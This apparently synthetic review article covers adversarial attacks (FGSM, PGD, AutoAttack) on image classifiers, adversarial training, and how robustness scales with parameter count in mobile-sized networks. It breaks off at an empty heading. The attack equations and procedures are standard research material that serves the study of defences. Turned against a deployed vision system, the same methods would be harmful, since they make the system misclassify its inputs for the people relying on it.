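# Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in mobile-sized neural networks, and what architecture search adds

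## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and mobile-sized networks

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly changes its input to make it fail. It is usually tested on image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier that gets nearly every ordinary test picture right can get most of them wrong after changes too faint for a person to notice. The standard remedy, adversarial training, uses such altered pictures as training data. This helps a good deal, but the network then makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and it usually needs more parameters (the numbers a network learns, also called weights) to become robust at all.

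Networks for phones, cameras and sensors have to work with few parameters. Researchers have tried to make these networks more robust without making them larger, both by training them better and by using architecture search, which automates the choice of a network's layers, widths and connections. They still disagree about how much each approach helps and how much of the improvement is due to the search.

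### Adversarial examples and attacks

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x as another valid image that lies within a distance ε of x and that the network assigns to a different class. The number ε is called the perturbation budget. Distance here means the largest change to any single pixel value, or the L∞ norm of the change. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common budget for small colour images is 8/255, which lets each value change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range.

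Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An image the network misclassifies without an attack counts as wrong in both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The choice of attack matters because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack overstates it.

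*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why changes of 3% can be enough to make a network misclassify an image. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and every weight has size 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights raises each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then moves the score in the same direction, and the total shift is 1,000 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.31. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.01. The aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays fixed. For a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 inputs, weights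 of the same size give a shift of about 0.96.

Deep networks are not linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues had to assume that they behave almost linearly near a given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts that assumption. In the networks it examined, an image and its adversarial counterpart fell on different linear pieces, and the networks were less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The sum above still shows how many small changes can add up to a large one, but it does not fully explain adversarial examples. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) still call the exact cause unknown.

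The linear picture did yield a fast attack. Training a network relies on a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network with weights θ does worse on image x with label y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by the whole budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

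One large step is a crude way to maximise a curved function. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The projection Π clips any pixel outside the budget or the valid range from 0 to 1 to the nearest allowed value. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps. FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks when run directly on the target network, because the attacker needs the network's architecture and weights to compute the gradient.

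PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual training loss (cross-entropy) becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein give an extreme example on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. At a budget of 8/255, one published defence had 89.48% robust accuracy against an improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 0% against the same PGD with a different loss.

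Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune:

- PGD with an automatic step size and the cross-entropy loss;
- the same PGD with a loss that does not depend on how confident the network is;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

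An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Brooks and colleagues note that it had become the standard benchmark by 2025, and the public benchmark RobustBench relies on it. Robust accuracy measured with PGD-20 is therefore not comparable to robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack.

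### Adversarial training

Adversarial training goes back to the same early work, in which Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on a mixture of clean and FGSM images. Its error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the FGSM images. The weakness of training on FGSM images is that the network can adapt to their narrow range of perturbations. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that, at large budgets, networks trained this way showed no robustness against PGD.

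Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal down as a min-max problem, which most later methods take as their starting point:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most for fixed weights. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, but when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD up to 100,000 times from random points around single images, the runs ended at nearly the same loss. This isn't proof, but they took it as evidence that PGD comes close to the best that any gradient-based attack can do.

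One training step on CIFAR-10, with their settings, goes as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of training images with their labels, and move each image to a random point within the budget of 8/255.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps, each of which moves every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss and then clips the result to the budget.
3. Feed the perturbed images to the network with their original, correct labels, compute the loss, and adjust the weights by one ordinary gradient step to lower it.
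4. Discard the perturbed images. The next batch faces a slightly different network and needs new ones.

Danskin's theorem justifies the third step for smooth functions. Although the worst perturbation shifts as the weights change, the gradient at the inner maximum is a valid descent direction for the whole min-max problem. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because real networks are not smooth and seven steps find only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training. Each update needs seven gradient computations to build the adversarial images and one more to change the weights, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

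The network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way reached 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. At the budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Croce and Hein later tested the released model and measured 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. This training therefore made the network robust on somewhat under half of the test images but lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points.

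It did so with a very large network, whose widest layers have 640 channels (parallel maps of features). A single 3 × 3 convolution between two such layers has about 3.7 million weights, which is more than some complete phone networks have.

### How mobile networks save parameters

"Mobile-sized" here means networks of roughly ten thousand to six million parameters. The smallest are meant for microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside sensors and wearables. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025) report in *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* that these chips have a few kilobytes to several hundred kilobytes of working memory and often less than one megabyte of permanent storage, or two in rare cases. Clock speeds run from tens to a few hundred megahertz, and many of the chips have no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, so engineers usually convert the weights to 8-bit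 integers. Even at one byte per weight, a network of three million parameters is too large for a chip with two megabytes of storage. Phones have far more memory and storage, and the constraints there are mostly speed and battery life.

Most of the saving comes from one change to the convolution, the basic layer of an image network. A standard 3 × 3 convolution computes each output channel from a 3 × 3 neighbourhood in every input channel. With 128 input and 128 output channels, it has 3 × 3 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 weights. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a family of networks built at Google that replace this with a depthwise-separable convolution, which has two stages. A depthwise convolution first applies one 3 × 3 filter to each channel, using 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 weights. A pointwise (1 × 1) convolution then mixes the channels at each position, using 128 × 128 =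 16,384 weights. Together they use 17,536 weights, or 12% of the original number. In general, for N output channels and k × k filters, the fraction of weights that remains is 1/N + 1/k².

Replacing standard convolutions with separable ones reduces clean accuracy only slightly. Howard and colleagues trained both versions of a network on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The standard version had 29.3 million parameters and reached 71.7% accuracy, while the separable version had 4.2 million and reached 70.6%. Both used ordinary training and were tested on clean images, so the results don't measure how removing 25 million parameters affects accuracy under attack.

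Two later building blocks recur in the work on small robust networks. One is the inverted bottleneck of *MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018). A 1 × 1 convolution expands a thin layer to six times as many channels, a 3 × 3 depthwise convolution filters them, and a second 1 × 1 convolution projects the result back to a thin layer. This last projection is linear because the usual non-linear function would destroy information when there are so few channels. Where the block's input and output have the same shape, a shortcut adds the input to the output. The standard model has 3.4 million parameters.

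*ShuffleNet V2* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) splits the channels in half at the start of each block and passes one half through unchanged. The other half goes through a 1 × 1 convolution, a 3 × 3 depthwise convolution and another 1 × 1 convolution. The block then joins the halves and shuffles the channels so that information can pass between the two halves. The published versions range from 1.4 to 7.4 million parameters.

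A mobile-sized network can be small in parameter count, FLOPs or latency. The parameter count determines how much storage the weights take up. FLOPs are the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one input, and latency is the time a particular device takes to process it. A designer can change one of these measures without changing another. For example, when Howard and colleagues reduced the input images from 224 to 128 pixels a side, multiply-adds fell from 569 million to 186 million, while the parameter count stayed at 4.2 million.

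FLOPs do not determine latency either. Ma and colleagues compared two stacks of 1 × 1 convolutions with equal FLOPs, one ordinary and one with its channels divided into eight separate groups. The grouped version had more channels to move in and out of memory. It processed 634 batches per second on a graphics processor, compared with 2,451 for the ordinary version, and 27.8 images per second on a phone chip, compared with 40.0. Ma and colleagues count a multiplication and its addition as one FLOP, while others count two, so the 300 million multiply-adds of MobileNetV2 can appear elsewhere as 600 million FLOPs.

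### Architecture search

Engineers designed the MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2 blocks by hand, whereas architecture search leaves some design decisions to an algorithm. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides any such method into a search space, a search strategy and a way to estimate how good a candidate architecture is.

The search space is the set of networks that the algorithm may choose from. The designer might fix a chain of blocks and let the algorithm choose the type, filter size and width of each one, or let it design a single block, which is then repeated through the whole network. Twenty positions with four options each already give about a trillion networks. A well-chosen space makes the search easier, but it also limits the results to networks that fit the designer's beliefs about what a good one looks like.

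The search method decides which candidates to try next. Random search picks them at random. Evolutionary methods keep a population of networks, alter the better ones slightly (by adding a layer or widening a filter, for example) and keep the altered networks that perform well. Reinforcement learning trains a second model to propose architectures, with their accuracy as the reward. Gradient-based methods run all the options for a layer side by side, learn a weight for each, and keep the option with the largest weight. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 that Elsken and colleagues cite, evolution and reinforcement learning ended at about 3.5% test error and random search at about 4%, which suggests that much of the quality came from the search space.

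Evaluating candidates takes most of the computing time. The most direct method is to train every candidate in full and test it on held-out data. One early search, from 2017, used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks with ordinary training. A search for robust networks needs more computation, because adversarial training takes eight times as much as ordinary training and each candidate must also be attacked to score it. It also needs at least two scores per candidate, since accuracy and robustness can conflict, as *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out. Such a search often returns a Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one objective without losing on another.

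Architecture search commonly reduces computation by training one large network, the supernet, whose weights many smaller candidates share. Each candidate, or subnet, is part of the supernet, so the algorithm can score it without training it from scratch. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a later survey of the field, notes that search and evaluation are no longer separable in such one-shot methods. These methods assume that the subnets that score best with shared weights would also do best if each were trained alone, an assumption that needs checking in every case.

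## Why robustness usually needs more parameters

Whether a small network is less robust than a large one depends on how they are trained. With ordinary training, strong attacks defeat both. With adversarial training, the small network is usually less accurate on clean images and less robust, though there are exceptions. The claim that small networks are less robust can refer to either kind of training, and the evidence for each is quite different.

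### After ordinary training, size gives little protection

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 public ImageNet classifiers in *Beyond Accuracy*, most of them without adversarial training. For each network, they measured the share of clean accuracy that remained under FGSM and under ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, then averaged the two shares. The average was 2% for MobileNetV2, which has about 4 million parameters. It was 3% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 26 million parameters whose blocks add their input to their output, and 2% for VGG16, an older design with 138 million parameters and no such shortcuts. Under AutoAttack, nearly all the networks without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy.

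Over the whole collection, the rank correlation between parameter count and surviving accuracy was a weak 0.18, where 1 would mean that the larger network always did better. The networks also differed in design, training data and training recipe, so this correlation does not isolate the effect of extra parameters.

Measured robustness also depends on the attack. Across 19 architectures, Hesse and colleagues compared standard training with a modern recipe that runs for 600 epochs (passes through the training data). Under FGSM and PGD, the modern recipe scored 0.47 and standard training scored 0.12, but under AutoAttack they scored 0.05 and 0.03. Adversarial training helped even under AutoAttack, where eleven adversarially trained networks averaged 0.68, while ordinary networks with the same average size, 86 million parameters, scored 0.04.

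Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, found much the same for networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. They were responding to Mądry and colleagues' observation that, among networks trained on clean images, those with few parameters were the most vulnerable. If that held generally, it would be a problem for embedded devices.

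Arnab and colleagues compared two light networks, E-Net (1.5 megabytes of weights) and ICNet (30.1 megabytes), with Dilated-Net (512.6 megabytes). At four bytes per weight, that is roughly 0.4, 7.5 and 128 million parameters. They scored each network by dividing the overlap between predicted and true regions on attacked images by the same overlap on clean images. The attacks affected the three networks to a similar degree. Dilated-Net did better only against single-step attacks with budgets of at least 4/255, and had no such advantage against the stronger iterative attack.

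Adding a module to Dilated-Net made it slightly less robust, although the extra parameters raised its clean accuracy. The comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because E-Net and ICNet have their own designs with many shortcut connections. Still, it shows that a small network can be at least as robust as a large one after ordinary training. None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the study does not show whether this also holds after adversarial training.

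### Adversarial training at different sizes

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of capacity, meaning how complicated a function a network can represent, by changing a network's width and keeping the rest of its design. For MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, they began with two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units. This network has about 13,000 weights, which puts it at the bottom of the mobile-sized range. They then repeatedly doubled the number of filters and units, and at each size trained one network on clean images, one on FGSM images and one on PGD images. The budget was 0.3, almost ten times 8/255.

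With PGD training, the small networks failed to learn and predicted the same digit for every image, which is right about one time in ten with or without an attack. Networks of the same size learned the task from clean images, so they had enough capacity to recognise digits but not to do so under this attack.

The training loss helps explain why a network would learn such a useless answer. A network that ignores the image and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and no attack can raise it. If the network uses the image but the attack can push the probability of the correct digit down to 1%, its loss on the attacked image is ln 100, or about 4.6. PGD training counts only the loss on attacked images, so a network that cannot learn a robust rule gets a lower loss by ignoring its input.

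Larger networks did learn such a rule. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues released had 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units, four doublings up from the smallest network. Each doubling roughly quadruples the weights in the largest layer, and the released network has about 3.3 million weights. It reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% robust accuracy under their strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts, with a perturbation budget of 0.3.

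The CIFAR-10 comparison includes only two sizes, the large network described earlier and a ResNet of the same design with layers a tenth as wide. Each layer of the narrow network has a tenth as many input and output channels, so the network has about a hundredth of the parameters. Counting parameters layer by layer gives about 0.46 million for the narrow network, which is mobile-sized, and 46 million for the wide one. PGD here uses 20 steps and a budget of 8/255.

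| Training images | Narrow, clean | Wide, clean | Narrow, PGD-20 | Wide, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.7% | 95.2% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 87.4% | 90.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

As on ImageNet, both networks had almost no robustness to PGD without adversarial training (top row). Extra parameters did not make training against a weak attack effective (middle row).

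The bottom row is the most relevant to mobile networks. Switching from clean to PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 points in the wide one. The hundredfold increase in parameters therefore helped mainly by preserving clean accuracy, and it raised robust accuracy by only 2.1 points.

Robust accuracy improved so little because the wide network did much better on its training images than on new ones. After PGD training, the loss on perturbed training images was 1.11 for the narrow network and 0.02 for the wide one, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 33% and 98% for the correct class. The narrow network could not fit the perturbed images it had trained on, while the wide network fitted nearly all of them but withstood the attack on less than half of the test images. More capacity lets a network fit perturbed training images, but it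 doesn't guarantee that robustness carries over to new ones.

### Separating boxes instead of points

Mądry and colleagues also gave a geometric reason to expect robustness to need capacity. An ordinary classifier has to put each training image on the correct side of a decision boundary, while a robust one has to do the same for every image within the budget around it. Under the L∞ norm, these images fill a box centered on the original, with sides of length 2ε. A boundary that separates the original images can still cut through their boxes, and the part of a box on the wrong side consists of adversarial examples.

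A two-dimensional example shows how much harder the task can become. Crosses lie at height 1 and horizontal positions 0, 4, 8 and so on. Circles lie at height 0.5 and horizontal positions 2, 6, 10 and so on. A horizontal line at height 0.75 separates the two classes, however many points there are.

If an attacker can move each point by up to 0.5 in each direction, every point becomes a square with sides of length 1. The squares around the crosses reach down to height 0.5, and those around the circles reach up to 1, so no straight line can pass below the crosses' squares and above the circles' squares. A robust boundary still exists, because neighbouring squares have a horizontal gap of 1 between them, but it has to rise over every circle and dip under every cross.

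In a network with one hidden layer of the usual piecewise-linear units, each unit can add one bend to the decision boundary, so separating a hundred alternating points robustly takes roughly a hundred units, whereas the clean task needed none. Deeper networks can make the bends with fewer units, but the robust boundary is still more complicated than the clean one, and its complexity grows with the number of points.

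The argument shows that robustness *can* require more capacity. How much it requires for real images depends on how the classes are arranged in pixel space, which a two-dimensional drawing cannot show.

### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They treat robustness as smoothness and measure it with the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input. If this constant is small, the output cannot change abruptly.

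Their theorem concerns a function with p adjustable parameters that fits n training examples, each with d input values. It makes three main assumptions:

- The labels contain some noise that nobody could predict from the input, and the function fits the training labels more closely than this noise should allow. In other words, it has memorised part of the noise.
- The parameters have bounded size, and a small change in them makes only a small change in the function. This rules out tricks such as hiding the whole dataset in the digits of one parameter.
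- The inputs come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of a deviation t from its average must fall at least as fast as exp(−d·t²/(2cL²)), up to a factor of 2, for some constant c. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions have this property when suitably scaled.

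Under these assumptions, with high probability, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

L ≳ √(n · d / p)

where the sign ≳ hides constants, logarithmic factors and a factor for how far the function fits below the noise level.

The core of the proof is a counting argument. The output of a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L barely varies over typical inputs, so the function is unlikely to match the random part of n labels. The probability of a match is about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so for at least one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the bound that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

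About n parameters can be enough to memorise n labels, but with p = n the bound on the Lipschitz constant is √d, which grows with image size. Making the bound independent of image size takes about n × d parameters, so smooth memorisation needs about d times as many parameters as memorisation alone.

For CIFAR-10, n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, so nd is 153.6 million. For a mobile-sized network with p = 2 million parameters, the formula gives √76.8, or about 9. Quadrupling p would halve this number, and reducing it to 1 would take about 154 million parameters.

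The 9 is not even a rough estimate for a real network, because the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The formula is useful mainly for comparing sizes. It also gives only a lower bound. It rules out very smooth functions in small families that meet its assumptions, but it does not guarantee that training will find a smooth function in a large family.

The theorem also assumes that a function has fitted noise in its training labels, but small adversarially trained networks often cannot fit their training data at all. It may well not apply to Mądry and colleagues' narrow ResNet, which had a training loss of 1.11. Photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry in all 3,072 dimensions either, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related. When Bubeck and Sellke discuss real image data, they treat the comparison as speculative and use an effective dimension far below the number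 of pixels. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 30, for example, the same formula would give 0.9 for two million parameters, which would be no significant obstacle to robustness.

Finally, the Lipschitz constant and robust accuracy measure different things. The Lipschitz constant is the function's steepest rate of change anywhere in the input space, using Euclidean distance, while robust accuracy depends on what happens near the test images when the change to each pixel is limited. A network can therefore have a large Lipschitz constant because it is steep far from any test image. A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a function that gives the same output for every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero but is useless as a classifier.

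The theorem therefore supports the general direction of Mądry and colleagues' results but does not predict how many points of robust accuracy a phone network will lose. It also provides no basis for choosing between two architectures with the same parameter count, because p is the only feature of the network in the formula.

### Newer comparisons

More recent measurements mostly show that small networks are less robust than large ones, but by less than the theory might suggest. In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) tested ResNet-50 and MobileNetV3, a successor to MobileNetV2, against PGD-20 at 8/255. They trained both with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty when a perturbation changes the network's output.

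| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 84.7% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV3 | 4.2 million | 80.0% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 23.7 million | 54.6% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV3 | 4.3 million | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On CIFAR-10, MobileNetV3 was 4.7 points less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images and 4.0 points less accurate under PGD-20. It kept 61% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 62% for ResNet-50, so it was hardly more fragile on the images it could classify. Its lower clean accuracy accounted for most of the gap under attack.

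On CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but spreads them over 100 classes, the order under attack was reversed. MobileNetV3 was 1.4 points more robust than ResNet-50, and its clean accuracy was only 1.2 points lower. The test set has 10,000 images, so the sampling error on each robust accuracy is about 0.4 points, and the difference is probably not just luck in the choice of test images. The difference could still vary between training runs, and there is only one figure for each network. However, MobileNetV3 was also more robust when Mousavi and colleagues trained both networks to imitate a larger robust one, reaching 28.7% against 26.5% for ResNet-50.

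Overfitting is a plausible explanation. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and a larger network may memorise perturbed versions of those images without becoming more robust on new ones. That would fit the training losses of Mądry and colleagues' wide ResNet, but nobody has tested it for this pair of networks. The two also have different building blocks, so parameter count alone does not explain the deficit on CIFAR-10 or the advantage on CIFAR-100.

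The formula from the universal law cannot explain the reversal. Both datasets have the same number of images and pixels, and the formula does not include the number of classes. It therefore gives the same values for both datasets, about 6 for MobileNetV3 and 2.6 for ResNet-50.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made a wider comparison in *Defense That Attacks*, training 36 architectures on ImageNet with free adversarial training. This method reduces computation by using each gradient calculation to update both the weights and the perturbation. The perturbation budget in training was 2/255, and the table gives robust accuracy at the same budget for some of the networks.

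| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Small | 2.6 million | 56.6% | 27.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.5 million | 58.5% | 30.0% |
| MobileNet | 4.3 million | 60.0% | 29.6% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5.5 million | 58.8% | 29.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 million | 64.7% | 34.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.4 million | 62.2% | 33.0% |
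| EfficientNet-B7 | 66.7 million | 68.6% | 40.8% |

All four MobileNets were less accurate than ResNet-50, by 0.6 to 4.0 points on clean images and 1.5 to 4.1 points under attack. These gaps were modest for networks with between a tenth and a fifth of its parameters. As on CIFAR-10, the networks kept similar shares of their clean accuracy under attack, 48% to 51% for the MobileNets and 52% for ResNet-50.

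Within a family of similar designs, larger networks were usually more robust. From EfficientNet-B0 to B7, robust accuracy rose by six points as the parameter count grew more than twelvefold. ResNet-152 gained only 1.5 points over ResNet-50. In the newer EfficientNetV2 family, however, the largest network, with 119 million parameters, reached 37.7%, lower than the 40.2% reached by a network with 54 million.

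Differences between model families can be larger than any of these gains. EfficientNet-B0 beat ResNet-152 in both clean and robust accuracy with less than a tenth of the parameters. ViT-Tiny/16, a transformer with 5.7 million parameters, reached 26.0% robust accuracy, almost nine points below EfficientNet-B0, which is about the same size.

EfficientNet-B0's lead over ResNet-152 depends on the perturbation budget. The lead shrank to half a percentage point at 3/255, and at 4/255 ResNet-152 was ahead, with 14.1% against 13.6%. Awad and colleagues trained both networks against perturbations of only 2/255. They also used the same training settings for all the convolutional networks and stopped training based on the loss on clean images, which may have suited some designs better than others.

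## The conflict between clean and robust accuracy at a fixed size

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even in very large networks, so small size is only part of the problem. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for the models on RobustBench, the newest of which date from 2024. For 90 of the 186 models, Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same architecture after ordinary training. The robust versions' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Only one of the 90 beat its ordinary counterpart, by 0.4 points. These averages are rough, since the robust and ordinary networks came from different groups with different training recipes.

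Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable. Some attribute it to the data, which would mean it affects networks of any size. Others attribute it to current training methods or the limits of the networks.

### Features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task in which the cost is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees d + 1 numbers, or features:

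- x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise;
- each of the other d features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of x₁ gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of any single weak feature does so only 51% of the time. The average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations, and it gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely mostly on the weak features.

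An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. Their average then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time. A change of 0.06 cannot flip the sign of x₁, which is always 1 or −1.

The theorem covers every possible classifier for this task. If the clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker can change each feature by ε ≥ 2η, then

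robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is also 95%, which a classifier can reach by using x₁ alone.

The factor of 19 comes from examples in which x₁ and the weak features disagree. In 5% of clean examples, x₁ is wrong. A classifier with 1% total error can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so it must follow the weak features in at least 80% of them. In the other 95% of examples, x₁ is right. Once the attacker has reversed their weak features, these examples look exactly like clean examples of the opposite class in which x₁ is wrong. The classifier therefore follows the weak features at least 80% of the time here too, but now they point to the wrong class. It can be right on at most 20%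 of the 95%, which is 19% of all examples. The remaining 5% do not raise this limit, because after the attack all their features point to the wrong class.

More data or parameters would not change this result, but it does depend on the two conditions. If x₁ were always right, the limit would disappear, and with a budget well below 2η the weak features would stay useful under attack.

Real images may not resemble this task. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST, the ordinary one gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the robust one ignored pixels whose relation to the label fell below a certain threshold. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it only as the training set grew.

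### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts, and the split holds for any classifier and any data. Robust error is the share of images for which some perturbation within the budget, including no change at all, leads to a wrong answer. Such an image is either misclassified already, or correctly classified but so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation can carry it across. No image can be both, so the shares add up:

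robust error = natural error + boundary error

Mądry and colleagues' wide network had 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.8% accuracy under the PGD-20 attack. Its robust error of 54.2% was the sum of a 12.7% natural error and a measured boundary error of 41.5%.

Both parts can be zero at once, so the split does not imply a conflict. A conflict arises when moving the boundary away from some images pushes it across others. Brooks and colleagues describe this problem as one where increasing an image's margin, its distance to the nearest boundary, may shrink another image's margin.

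Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no error on clean inputs, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer is less accurate but more robust, since it is wrong half the time with or without an attack.

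Their training method, TRADES, has one loss term for each kind of error:

minimise over θ the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for image x. The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second penalises the network when its outputs for the clean and perturbed images differ. It does not use the true label, so even misclassified images contribute to it. PGD finds the perturbation, starting from a tiny random offset because the gradient of the second term is zero at the clean image.

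The weight 1/λ controls the balance. A small weight keeps training close to ordinary training, while a very large one favours a network that gives the same answer for every image, since no perturbation can change a constant output. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues has only one term, the loss on the perturbed image with its true label, so it has no such weight to adjust.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight for ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They used a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

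| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first gains in robustness sacrifice less clean accuracy per point than the last ones. Going from 0.1 to 0.4 added 15.0 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points, so more than four points were gained for each one lost. Going from 3 to 5 added 1.0 point of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points.

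The trade-off was much milder on MNIST with a budget of 0.1. Over the same range of weights, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point, while robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because MNIST is an easier task.

One pair of accuracies is not enough to compare two architectures, because ResNet-18's robust accuracy can vary by 24 points in the sweep, depending on the weight. A new architecture with higher robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy may simply be at a different point on the same kind of curve.

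### Does an accurate and robust classifier exist?

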